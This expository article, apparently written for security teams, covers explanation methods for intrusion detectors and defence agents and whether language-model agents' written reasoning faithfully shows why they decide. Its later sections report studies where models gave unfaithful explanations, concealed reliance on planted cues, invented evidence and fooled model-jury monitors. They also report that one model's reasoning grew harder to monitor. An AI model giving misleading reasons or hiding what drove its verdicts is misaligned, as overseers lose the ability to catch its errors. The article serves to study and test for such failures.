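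In Arreche and Abdallah's version of descriptive accuracy, engineers leave out the top features in both training and testing. But retraining produces a different detector, which can learn to use other features. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) removed 90.5% of the inputs, guided by one explainer's ranking, and retrained several classifiers. The median loss was 0.89 percentage points on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and missed attacks. Network records can contain so much redundant information that a retrained detector might do well without features the original relied on heavily. Changing only the inputs to the original detector gives better evidence about faithfulness.

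Arreche and Abdallah compared integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, on three public network traffic datasets. They report high robustness and completeness for these methods, which have access to the model's internal weights, whereas LIME and SHAP can work from inputs and outputs alone. They also argue that, with such access, a wrong explanation implies a fault in the model. The server example shows that this claim is too strong, because the choice of baseline can produce an unhelpful explanation even if the model is sound and the explainer reads every weight correctly.

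Faithfulness correlation leaves the detector unchanged. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, define it with a formula that amounts to this:

faithfulness = correlation, over many groups B, between Σ gᵢ (for i in B) and F(x) − F(x with B set to baseline)

The test picks a random group B of features and adds up the scores gᵢ that the explainer gave them. It then replaces those features with baseline values, runs the detector again and records how far its score falls. After repeating this for many groups, it calculates the correlation between the sums and the falls. A result near 1 means the detector's score falls further when the replaced group has a higher sum. A result near zero means the explainer's scores don't predict the falls, and a negative result means groups with higher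 sums tend to produce smaller falls.

This result also depends on the baseline. In the example, the shares are 0.45 for failed logins and 0.35 for a new country, and the test replaces one feature at a time. With the quiet account as the baseline, replacing the failed logins lowers the score by 0.60 and replacing the new country lowers it by 0.50. The larger share goes with the larger fall, so the correlation is +1. With the busy server as the baseline, replacing the failed logins changes nothing and replacing the country still lowers the score by 0.50, so the correlation is −1. (Two points with different values always give +1 or −1, so a real test needs many groups.) A vendor could therefore report a high or a low result for the same explanation of the same detector. The figure is hard to interpret unless the vendor also states the baseline and why it suits the network.

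### What the tests on network data found

Kalakoti and colleagues used alerts from the SOC at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia, where analysts labelled groups of alerts as important or irrelevant over 60 days in early 2022. They trained a neural network on a balanced sample of these groups and scored explanations of 2,000 of its decisions. DeepLIFT reached an average faithfulness correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.42 for LIME, 0.40 for SHAP and 0.18 for integrated gradients. DeepLIFT's explanations also changed least when the researchers slightly altered an alert.

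The gap is large, but the paper doesn't state which baseline the faithfulness test used. Zero is a common choice. In this dataset, −1 marks an attribute that an alert doesn't have, and the researchers rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. A baseline of zero would therefore mean "attribute missing" for many features, rather than "attribute has an ordinary value".

One input is the ID number of the detection rule that fired. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from a baseline to the input, and a path from zero to rule 4,000 passes through rule 3,000, which may concern an unrelated attack or not exist. That could be one reason the method did badly, though the researchers didn't test it.

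They also checked the explanations against five features that the university's analysts considered important. On average, DeepLIFT placed about 3.4 of the five among its top five, more than any other method. Kalakoti and colleagues count this as reliability, but it is closer to plausibility. If the network had learned to rely on a chance pattern in the data, a faithful explainer would show that and score poorly on this test. A related measure, the share of all credit that falls on the analysts' features, averaged 0.78 for DeepLIFT with a standard deviation of 25. A true share can't vary that much. Positive and negative scores can cancel out in the total, which makes the ratio very large, so a buyer should give this number little weight.

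El-Mahmoud and colleagues investigated a problem that could affect any of these methods: the explainer may run the detector on traffic that could never occur. In a real network record, a connection that uses UDP can't carry the control flags that belong to TCP, another protocol, and the average packet can't be longer than the longest one. An explainer that changes features independently can break both rules. Training doesn't prepare the detector for such records, so its scores for them may be unreliable, yet they help to determine the explanation.

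The researchers prove that LIME can explain two detectors differently even when they agree on all real traffic. In their simplest example, one detector always returns zero and the other returns the value of a feature v. Suppose v counts TCP flags in UDP connections, so that it is zero in every possible record. Both detectors then return zero on all real UDP traffic. But LIME changes v at random, creating impossible records that change only the second detector's score, so it reports v as important for that detector. If an explainer uses only valid records, and the two detectors return the same information for all of them, its explanations must be identical.

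To test whether such rules matter in practice, El-Mahmoud and colleagues built protocol-aware versions of the four explainers. Their version of LIME picks a protocol, draws features such as connection states from training records that use that protocol, varies the numerical features, and repairs any values that break a rule. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, they replaced the all-zero baseline with a real training record close to the detector's decision boundary. They compared the standard and protocol-aware versions on four public datasets (NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018) with three types of classifier.

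LIME changed the most. In six of its twelve tests, repeated runs of the standard version always gave the same top features. In those six tests, the protocol-aware version had an average overlap of 0.575, with individual results from 0.39 to 0.86. Overlap is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, so two lists of five with three features in common score 3/7, or 0.43. The standard version's perfect repetition depended on how LIME made its copies, but an analyst might have taken it as a reason to trust the explanations. LIME's faithfulness correlation also changed sign in five of the twelve tests, including all four with a neural network.

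The next table compares the average faithfulness results for neural networks. The two studies calculate the measure differently, so the ranking within each column is more informative than the differences between columns.

| Method | Kalakoti and colleagues | El-Mahmoud and colleagues, standard | El-Mahmoud and colleagues, protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
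| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

DeepLIFT ranked first on the Estonian alerts, while SHAP ranked first on the public datasets. The ranking seems to depend on the data, the model and the test, so a vendor can't prove its explanation method is best by citing a study that favours it. Buyers need results for the detector they are buying, preferably on their own traffic.

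The protocol-aware figures aren't the true values either, because El-Mahmoud and colleagues' faithfulness test replaced features with their averages, which can also break the protocol rules. They didn't measure how often the standard explainers used impossible records. They changed LIME's sampling and added the repairs at the same time, so the effect of each is unknown. They also left out settings that another team would need to repeat the tests exactly. The experiment shows that LIME's apparent quality depends heavily on how it makes its copies, but not which version describes the detector better.

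Different explainers often disagree about the same model. On one dataset, LIME's and SHAP's rankings of the same neural network's features were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.137. The protocol-aware versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed far more closely, with correlations above 0.9 on three of the four datasets. But both methods were applied to the same network, with baselines chosen by the same rule, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Analysts cannot see disagreements between methods if a product shows only one method's scores.

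Computing time also limits how many decisions a vendor can explain. Tolay ran TreeSHAP on 5,000 decisions about traffic from internet-connected devices. It took 701 seconds (about 140 milliseconds per decision) for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and 1.5 seconds (0.3 milliseconds per decision) for XGBoost, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The XGBoost explanations were faster but less stable, as their top features changed more often when Tolay made small alterations that left the verdict the same.

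Explaining only some decisions saves computing time, but if a vendor explains only escalated alerts, an analyst has no explanation to check when an alert is wrongly dismissed. Tolay tested rules for choosing which decisions to explain. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records, the rules still covered about 90% of the missed attacks and cut computing time by 28–32%. The savings were much smaller on the dataset's natural mix, in which attacks greatly outnumber harmless traffic. A working SOC sees far more harmless traffic than attacks, so its savings could differ from both results.

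Some researchers have designed explainers specifically for security models. LEMNA works broadly like LIME but fits a mixture of several simple formulas, and it can assign importance to neighbouring features together because bytes in a program often matter only in sequence. DeepAID is for detectors that learn what normal activity looks like. It finds a similar record that the detector would classify as normal and lists the differences as the explanation. xNIDS (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes into account earlier traffic that influenced the detector and uses the explanation to write blocking rules. If the explainer identifies the wrong address as the cause of an alert, an analyst who reads the explanation may notice, but an automatic rule would block an innocent user. A buyer should ask for a faithfulness test on the buyer's own traffic before letting any explainer write rules.

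### What defence agents do, and why

A detector gives each record one score, but a defence agent makes a series of choices, each of which affects what happens next. An engineer can still apply SHAP or integrated gradients to a single choice. For the winning entry in the CAGE 2 competition, the engineer could treat the agent's preference for "clean computer 7" as a score and find which observations raised it. A recent warning about computer 7 might have had the most influence, but finding this wouldn't show whether cleaning the computer worked.

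Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, studied behaviour instead. They examined the winning agent, from team Cardiffuni, and the third-placed agent, from team Mindrake. Both agents faced opponents that the organisers had scripted, which is usual in these competitions according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). The researchers ran 9,000 simulated episodes for each agent and saved the true state of every exposed computer before each of the defender's moves, so that they could compare the state of an action's target before and after. When the attacker and defender acted on different computers in the same step, the researchers could tell which of them had caused each change.

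These logs showed habits that the competition score did not. About 56% of the Cardiffuni agent's actions were attempts to remove an intruder from a computer. "Remove" works only if the intruder has ordinary user access, which was true in fewer than 1% of attempts. One reason for the habit is that the competition did not penalise attempts to remove an intruder who wasn't there, so training did little to discourage them. On a real network, repeated attempts to remove intruders from healthy computers could interrupt people's work.

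Both agents also used "Restore", which returns a computer to a known state. This disrupts work on the computer and reduces the agent's reward. In roughly 65–70% of cases the intruder had only user access, so Remove would have worked without the penalty. The agents may not have understood the difference between the two actions, or they may have used Restore as a precaution. They couldn't see the true state that the researchers recorded, and an intruder with full control does more damage, so restoring a computer may be sensible when the level of access is unclear. An engineer could test this by giving the agent a clear sign that the intruder has only user access. If the agent switches to Remove, uncertainty was probably the reason it used Restore.

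In the logs, decoys, which are fake services meant to attract an attacker, blocked up to 94% of the attempts that would have given the attacker immediate full control of a computer. But there were often more successful attempts to gain ordinary user access when decoys were present. Both agents usually removed an intruder within one or two steps.

Claypoole and colleagues used a simulator, which can report the true state of every computer. No SOC has that information, and on a live network the defender may never learn whether a restored machine was infected. Their method is therefore most useful before deployment, on a test network where engineers control the attack. Even there, it shows what an agent does and how well the agent performs, but further experiments are needed to show which observations caused its choices.

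### Explanation during training, and C-MADF

Engineers can also save copies of an agent at intervals during training and run the same kind of analysis on each one. In the Cardiffuni case, this could have shown when the useless Remove actions became common, and the engineers could have added a small penalty for them and trained again. The organisers have since made a similar change. According to Claypoole and colleagues, CAGE Challenge 4 penalises a defender whose actions stop ordinary users from doing their jobs.

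A more ambitious approach restricts what the agent can learn to do. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) propose a system called C-MADF. It estimates from past logs which events cause which others, then uses those estimates to build a map of permitted investigation steps. For example, the map doesn't allow an agent to go straight from the first alert to declaring the threat over. The system then trains two agents that can choose only permitted steps. Training rewards one mainly for stopping threats and the other mainly for opposing disruptive actions that lack enough evidence. If the agents disagree strongly, the system hands the case to a person.

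This design makes part of the explanation easy to verify. If the system reports that it gathered evidence before isolating a computer, an engineer can check this against the permitted steps and the log. The two agents' disagreements are also easier to explain than usual, since the agents have the same structure and differ mainly in their rewards. However, the map is an estimate and may permit steps that make no sense. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chance of an invalid step is never more than ρ, an investigation of T steps contains at most ρT invalid steps on average. With a 2% chance and ten steps, that is an average of at most one invalid step in every five investigations. An engineer would need to estimate ρ on the network in question before relying on this limit.

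C-MADF also gives each decision an Explainability-Transparency Score, or ETS, between 0 and 1. If the score falls below a threshold, a person decides. The basic formula is:

ETS = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to one. Clarity is higher when a few features receive most of the credit and when small changes to the input do not change the order of the agent's preferred actions. Completeness is higher when the agent's training included many similar situations and when the credit is spread over varied features. Confidence is higher when the agent clearly prefers one action, its estimates of that action's value vary little, and the two agents agree.

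These parts can conflict, because clarity rises when the credit is concentrated on a few features and completeness rises when it is spread out. A clear explanation can also offset low confidence. With equal weights, a decision that scores 0.9 for clarity, 0.9 for completeness and 0.3 for confidence receives 0.70 overall, so a system with a hypothetical threshold of 0.65 wouldn't escalate it on this score. A separate limit on disagreement between the agents would catch some of these cases. El-Mahmoud and colleagues avoid the problem in their own audit by reporting faithfulness, stability and other qualities separately, so a good result on one can't hide a bad result on another.

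The paper is also unclear about how C-MADF calculates and uses the score. It gives two versions of the confidence formula. One converts a disagreement of 2 into 0.14 and the other into 0.33, which could change whether a person sees the case. Zhang and colleagues write that the ETS is part of the training objective, but also that the interface that computes it doesn't affect what the agents learn, and their list of rewards doesn't include it. In their step-by-step procedure, the system simulates or carries out an action before it calculates the score. If it carries out the action, a low score would bring in a person only after the system had isolated the computer.

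Zhang and colleagues tied the score to the agent's decisions by choosing its weights to match a target. The target reflects whether the recommended action was correct, whether the reasoning fitted the causal map, and whether the agent's output stayed stable under small disturbances. They describe two checks on held-out data. The first measures how closely the score predicts the target, and the second tests whether the score rises with the amount of evidence and with agreement between the two agents. They report strong results for the second check, but agreement is one of the score's inputs, so some of that relationship follows from the formula.

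Even perfect results on these checks wouldn't establish faithfulness. An agent can be right, stable and well supplied with evidence even if the features shown to the analyst had little effect on its choice. An engineer could test the explanation by removing or changing the evidence it cites and running the agent again to see whether the action changes. Doing the same with evidence that the explanation treats as unimportant should leave the action unchanged. If the ETS measures the quality of explanations, those with high scores should pass this test more often than those with low scores.

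C-MADF's detection results also don't show whether its explanations describe how it decides. On CICIoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, the system raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless records, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier detectors, and it missed 3.9% of attacks. The dataset is a recording, so isolating a computer can't change the traffic that follows. Engineers would need a simulator or a test network to find out whether the system's actions work and whether the cited evidence led to them.

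## Does a language-model agent's written reasoning show why it decided?

A language-model agent writes its own explanations, unlike a classifier, which needs a separate program to explain its decisions. When the agent closes a login alert, it might write, "The employee signed in from Portugal, and her calendar shows a conference in Lisbon." Both statements may be true even if the agent closed the alert for another reason. This problem affects both the agent's chain of thought and the reasons it writes for the analyst.

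### A working step, a later justification or both

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and calculates each one from all the text before it, so anything an agent writes before its verdict can influence the verdict. Suppose an agent has to count failed logins across several logs. It writes a running total, reads that total back and escalates the alert because the number is high. The chain of thought is then part of how the agent reached its verdict, and a low total would have led to a different one.

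But the model also does a lot of calculation that it never writes down, and this can settle the verdict before the first word of reasoning. If the alert's title resembles thousands of false alarms in the training data, the agent may already be set to close the alert, whatever it writes next. Its chain of thought then only justifies the verdict, even though it appears first. Written reasoning can also be partly calculation and partly justification. For example, the agent may count the logins correctly but stop as soon as the total supports the verdict it already favoured.

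Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe another possibility, that the model may need the extra calculation it performs while writing even though the words don't reflect that calculation. Deleting the text would then make the answer worse, but reading it would not show why the model gave that answer.

Any of these processes could produce the same fluent paragraph, so we can't tell from the wording alone which one occurred. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) asked two small language models to judge from the text alone whether chains of thought were faithful. On four expert-labelled datasets, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts) ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. Larger models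 might do better.

Wang and colleagues' own detector reads activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text, and averaged about 0.74 across these four datasets and a fifth. But the activations came from two open models reading finished chains of thought, many of which other models had written, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For those texts, the detector measured how a second model responded to the reasoning and had no access to the calculation behind the original answer.

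### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is about whether the written reasoning shows what caused a decision, whereas monitorability is about whether an analyst or a monitoring program can use that reasoning to detect or predict some behaviour.

Unfaithful written reasoning can still be useful for monitoring. An agent might skip its searches when the queue is long and write "consistent with routine maintenance" each time. That isn't its real reason, but a supervisor who has noticed the pattern can use the phrase to find the alerts the agent didn't investigate. Faithful reasoning can also fail to help, as when an agent describes its analysis of a malicious program accurately but in such technical detail that the analyst on duty can't spot the mistake in the analysis.

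Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. Their standard for faithfulness is demanding. The model's activations must contain the content of a reasoning step, and that content must help cause the output. For monitorability, they require a specified monitor to detect a specified behaviour better than a simple baseline on cases the monitor hasn't seen.

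The first study used 200 tasks in which DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a pattern in the model's activations associated with identifying a flaw and suppressed it. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis using the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. The jury's grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, whereas a rule that always answered "correct" would have matched 53% of the time.

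In one case, the jury unanimously accepted DeepSeek-14B's claim that zero bytes inside a piece of text would make a program underestimate the text's length and write past the end of its memory. But the attack can't work, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same zero byte.

The second study planted a false expert opinion in general-knowledge questions. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 selected cases into those where the opinion had changed the answer and those where it hadn't, but so did a rule that used only the final answer. The monitor's success therefore doesn't show that the chain of thought helped. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model that controlled its response to the planted opinion failed.

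Neither study fully separates the two properties. The first study's 15 changed verdicts, against as many as 11, are modest evidence of a causal role, and Li and colleagues don't claim to have validated the reasoning as faithful. Grading an analysis is also harder than noticing, for example, that an agent skipped a search. But the jury had the correct answers and was still fooled by a plausible security argument, which matters for SOCs that plan to have one language model review another's reasons.

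Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a chain of thought attach a "licensing statement". It identifies the property and the material examined, which could be activations, the raw chain of thought, a processed summary or the explanation shown to users. It also marks each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. Suppose a vendor tests an agent's raw chain of thought but shows customers a summary written by another model. The vendor's claim that analysts can see why the agent closed an alert would then depend on the summary matching the raw chain of thought, which the vendor hasn't tested. The summary may leave out doubts or add a reason.

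### Changing one fact

An engineer can test an agent's written reasons by changing the evidence they cite and running the agent again, a method that could also test C-MADF's explanations. In an invented example, an employee who works in Manchester appears to sign in from Brazil after several failed attempts. The agent escalates the alert and writes, "The sign-in came from a country where this employee has never worked." The engineer copies the case to a test system, changes the source country to the United Kingdom and runs the agent again.

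| Result of the change | The original reasons cited the country | The original reasons did not cite the country |
|---|---|---|
| The agent now dismisses the alert | The country mattered, as the agent reported | The agent left out a fact that affected its verdict |
| The agent still escalates the alert | The country was irrelevant, or the other evidence was enough without it | The test found no omission |

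The engineer should also compare the agent's reasons in the two cases. If the agent dismisses the altered alert because "the sign-in came from the employee's usual country", its reasons have changed along with its verdict. If it instead writes that she used her normal laptop, its explanation omits the country, which is the only difference between the cases.

An unchanged verdict needs a further test, because the failed logins might justify escalation by themselves. The engineer can remove them and change the country again. If the verdict now changes with the country, the agent had two sufficient reasons, and citing the country was not necessarily unfaithful.

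The altered case also has to be consistent. The country may appear in the alert, in the logs the agent searches and in the record of the internet address. If the engineer changes only the alert, the agent may escalate because its sources contradict each other, and the test will measure the agent's response to the contradiction.

One pair of runs isn't enough, because a language model can give different answers and explanations for identical inputs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) emphasises. Suppose the agent escalates the Brazilian sign-in in 90% of runs and the British one in 25%. The country has a large effect, but a single pair of runs would still give the same verdict for both sign-ins 30% of the time.

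Researchers have exposed false explanations in recent models by changing the facts of a question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Chance can affect a single comparison, but Claude Opus 4.5 responded similarly to the same question.

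A medical case resembles alert triage more closely. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) described to the open model Olmo3-7B two patients who differed only in genetic risk of diabetes. The model answered that the lower-risk patient did not have diabetes, and its reasoning discounted genetic risk and named glucose as the main factor. It then answered that the higher-risk patient, whose glucose was the same, did have diabetes. An analyst who trusted a similar explanation from a security agent would check the wrong field.

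### Planting a cue

A cue test adds something that shouldn't decide the case and checks whether the agent admits to having relied on it. For a security agent, it could work like this:

1. The engineer runs a set of alerts and records the verdicts.
2. The engineer adds a note to each alert, such as "The shift lead thinks this one is harmless", with no supporting evidence.
3. The engineer runs the alerts again, several times each, and keeps those where the note regularly changes the verdict to dismissal.
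4. A reader checks whether the agent's reasons for those dismissals acknowledge that the note influenced the verdict.

This test is useful because the engineer knows one cause of the changed verdict. If the agent writes only about the sign-in's time and location, its account is incomplete.

But a mention of the cue isn't always an admission that it affected the answer. In Li and colleagues' study, 73% of a small selected set of chains of thought mentioned the false expert opinion, but the researchers couldn't establish that these mentions described how the opinion had affected the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found one way such a mention can mislead. They added sentences like "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer" to 150 medical questions, always naming a wrong option, and compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason in fewer tokens, which makes a model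 cheaper to run.

After training heavily shortened the chain of thought in one version of Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that it ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training. After heavy shortening, the smaller Qwen3-4B mentioned the cue as confirmation of its own clinical argument in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. One chain of thought read, "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". A security agent that wrote "The shift lead correctly notes that this is a backup job" would give the analyst the impression of two independent judgements when there was only one.

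Shortening the reasoning didn't always hide a cue's influence. When the cue was information about a user's views, none of the models with shortened reasoning scored more than 0.08 below its original version on a monitorability scale from 0 to 1. A buyer can't assume that a long chain of thought shows more accurately why an agent decided, but should repeat the test if a vendor shortens the reasoning to save money.

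Cue tests have become less informative for the strongest models. Summarizing the work, Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such cues reliably and that Anthropic retired the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". If a note changes only three of 200 verdicts, we would learn little about why the agent reached the other 197, even if it acknowledged the note in all three cases.

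A vendor should therefore report how many verdicts the cue changed and in how many of those the agent acknowledged the cue. Buyers can also choose cues that resemble material in their own alerts, such as an old ticket that closed a similar case or a comment inside a script. An attacker could write such a comment, so an agent that follows it has a security problem even if its written reasoning mentions the comment.

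### Predicting the agent's next decision

Another approach asks whether explanations help someone to predict what the agent will do. If an agent escalates a sign-in "because the country is new to the account", a reader should expect it to treat a similar sign-in from a familiar country more leniently. Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

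NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations) / (1 − accuracy without explanations)

For each case, a second model, the predictor, sees the original input, the first model's answer and an altered input. It predicts the first model's answer to the altered input, once without the explanation and once with it. Suppose the predictor is right about 140 of 200 altered alerts without explanations and 155 with them. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 77.5%, which closes a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction, so the NSG is 25%. A score of zero means the explanations don't help, and a negative score means they mislead on average.

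The score's meaning depends largely on how the altered cases are chosen. If each case changes only one feature, the test misses reasons that depend on a combination, such as a new country together with failed logins. Random edits can produce cases that make no sense. If the new case is too different, the predictor needs facts that are not in the explanation. Mayne and colleagues instead paired real records that differed in at most two features. They tested 18 models, using five predictors and 7,000 pairs from seven datasets about health, business and ethics.

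Explanations improved prediction for every model, with NSG between 11% and 37%. But 5–15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%. At that rate, a SOC that read 1,000 explanations a day would see 77 highly misleading ones, although the rate for security alerts could be quite different.

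A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it were unrelated to the model's reasoning. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The leading GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across the five families, the models' own explanations scored between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points higher than the substitutes. That is evidence of some self-knowledge, but the substitutes still produced most of the gain. A high NSG is therefore stronger evidence of predictability than of faithfulness.

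NSG also falls when a model's answers vary between runs. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the original Olmo3-7B gave its most common answer in 99.4% of repeated runs on the diabetes dataset, and its NSG was 76.7%. After one kind of training to shorten its reasoning, consistency fell to 83.5% and NSG to 11.8%. The model still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. An engineer who sees a low score should rerun the same alerts to see whether the agent's reasons are poor or its verdicts vary by chance.

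For Lewis-Lim and colleagues' original models, the average gain in prediction accuracy came from cases where the altered input left the model's answer unchanged. When the answer changed, predictions made with the chain of thought were 2–3 points less accurate than those made without it. These were small open models, but analysts most need explanations for the facts that turn an escalation into a dismissal, so a vendor should report results separately for cases where the answer changes. Neither study tested security alerts or investigations with many steps, and Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not provide enough assurance where safety is critical.

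### Do faithfulness scores measure faithfulness?

Many proposed scores measure the effect of changing the chain of thought instead of the input. An engineer deletes or corrupts a step and records how much the answer changes. Under these scores, the step counts as part of how the agent reached its answer if the answer changes a lot, and as a later justification if the answer hardly changes.

To test such scores, researchers need cases where they already know what caused the answer. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva built a dataset of such cases, BonaFide, for their 2026 meta-evaluation, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*. In the part that Wang and colleagues used, each question came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the dataset included only responses that followed the hint. A chain of thought counted as faithful if it acknowledged relying on the hint, and 87.5% of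 the 1,016 in Wang and colleagues' sample were unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that several scores based on disturbing the text or input did worse than chance in the meta-evaluation.

*Two Regimes* reports a similar result for a score called soft faithfulness, which it tested on texts that people had labelled. The score's AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen faithful text scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, was only 0.349. Chance gives 0.5, so the score tended to rank the texts in the wrong order. Among texts with correct answers, faithful reasoning averaged 0.230 and after-the-fact justifications averaged 0.405.

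The researchers suggest a plausible cause. A model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when someone deletes a step, but a model that depends on a made-up argument may not recover. Likewise, an agent that counted the failed logins correctly could count them again and keep its verdict, and the score would wrongly mark its reasoning as unfaithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a related failure in which one proposed score ranked two models in the wrong order, because removing the chain of thought changed the more faithful model's answers less.

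The human labels have limits too. The experts who labelled *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), the dataset used in *Two Regimes*, agreed closely about which chains of thought were faithful. But they judged the written reasoning without seeing the model's internal calculation, so they could agree and still be wrong. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) warns that such judgements may be unsound for this reason. BonaFide avoids much of the problem by planting a hint as the cause of the decision, but its labels cover only whether a text acknowledges that cause, so a text could acknowledge the hint and still misdescribe everything else.

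These results are a good reason to reject a vendor's single "faithfulness score", especially one based on deleting steps. Even so, if changing the country repeatedly reverses a verdict and the agent's reasons never mention the country, those reasons have left out something that mattered. The meta-evaluation itself relies on planted hints, which supports using cue tests as long as the cue changes verdicts. NSG can still be used to predict decisions, but not to prove what caused them. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that there is no accepted standard measure of faithfulness.

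### What developers disclose

A vendor that builds its agent on another company's model depends partly on what that company publishes. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against five indicators. Each indicator was covered by at least one company, but no company covered all five.

| Indicator | What it could tell a buyer | What the companies disclose |
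|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Whether independent researchers can read the raw chain of thought and check how far the model relies on it | Limited access, including a pilot in which developers shared raw text with METR, a non-profit evaluator |
| Naturalness | Whether a person can follow the text | All three report evidence but define readability differently |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the model's reasoning | Anthropic and OpenAI report different tests; Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety reports |
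| Detection | How often harmful behaviour gets past a monitor | All three report results, without a shared benchmark |
| Uplift | How much the text helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions | All three report comparisons, on different tasks |

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. If a vendor upgrades its agent to a newer model, the agent's verdicts could therefore improve while its written reasoning becomes less useful for oversight.

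Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish results from a suite of faithfulness tests, including cue tests, tests that disturb the chain of thought and tests that reword it. A suite would be more informative than a single score, but tests that disturb the chain of thought need care because several scores of that kind have ranked texts in the wrong order. Before publishing a test's score, developers should show that the test can separate known faithful cases from known unfaithful ones.

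Even a full set of disclosures would cover only the underlying model as the developer tested it. A security agent adds its own instructions, search tools and often a summary for the analyst, any of which can change the reasons the analyst sees. Of the five indicators, uplift may be the most useful for a SOC to measure on its own alerts. The SOC's engineers can ask one group of reviewers to find wrongly dismissed alerts using only the log of searches and results, and give a second group the same log with the agent's reasoning added. If the second group finds no more errors than the first, the reasoning isn't helping reviewers catch mistakes, however convincing they find it.

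## Does the record of an investigation support the verdict?

A reviewer can check an agent's verdict without knowing what caused it, by asking whether the evidence the agent retrieved justifies it. Suppose an agent closes an alert about a large upload at 3 a.m. and attributes the upload to a scheduled backup. A faithfulness test would check whether the backup led the agent to close the alert. The reviewer instead opens the backup log and checks whether a job ran at that time, on that computer, to that address. If it did, the evidence supports closing the alert, even if the agent would have closed it without considering the backup.

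This check is simpler than a faithfulness test because nobody has to rerun the model, but a supported verdict can still be wrong. For example, an attacker may have timed a theft to coincide with the backup. An unsupported verdict can also be correct. An agent that closes every alert without searching is usually right, and a reviewer has to read the investigation record to see that it did no work.

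### What the record must contain

| What to record | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The exact query, including the search terms, computer, account and time window | Whether the search covered the suspicious activity |
| The results as the agent received them | What the agent saw, if the logs have since changed or expired |
| Failed searches, with the error message | Whether a search found nothing or never ran |
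| Searches that ran and found nothing | How much of the investigation came up empty |
| A link from each claim to a specific log entry | Which evidence the agent relied on |
| The order of searches, verdicts and changes of verdict | Whether the evidence came before the verdict |

The links between an agent's citations and the log entries are easy to get wrong. An agent may cite "in-3" as its evidence, but *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) points out that this label identifies a log entry only if the record states which entry it refers to. Without that information, a reader can find every relevant passage in the logs and still have to guess which one the agent cited. When the researchers supplied the missing links, both readers they tested made better-grounded decisions.

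Software can check some citations. *Holmes* (2026) describes an agent that investigates attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic. For each item of key evidence in its report, the agent must quote the material it retrieved word for word, so a text search can expose an invented quotation. This check is useful because language models do invent evidence. In the tests for *SherAgent* (2026), an older model wrote plausible investigation reports that failed human verification because their facts were wrong. But a genuine quotation can be weak evidence. An attacker can name a malicious program "nightly-backup", and quoting that name accurately doesn't show what the program does.

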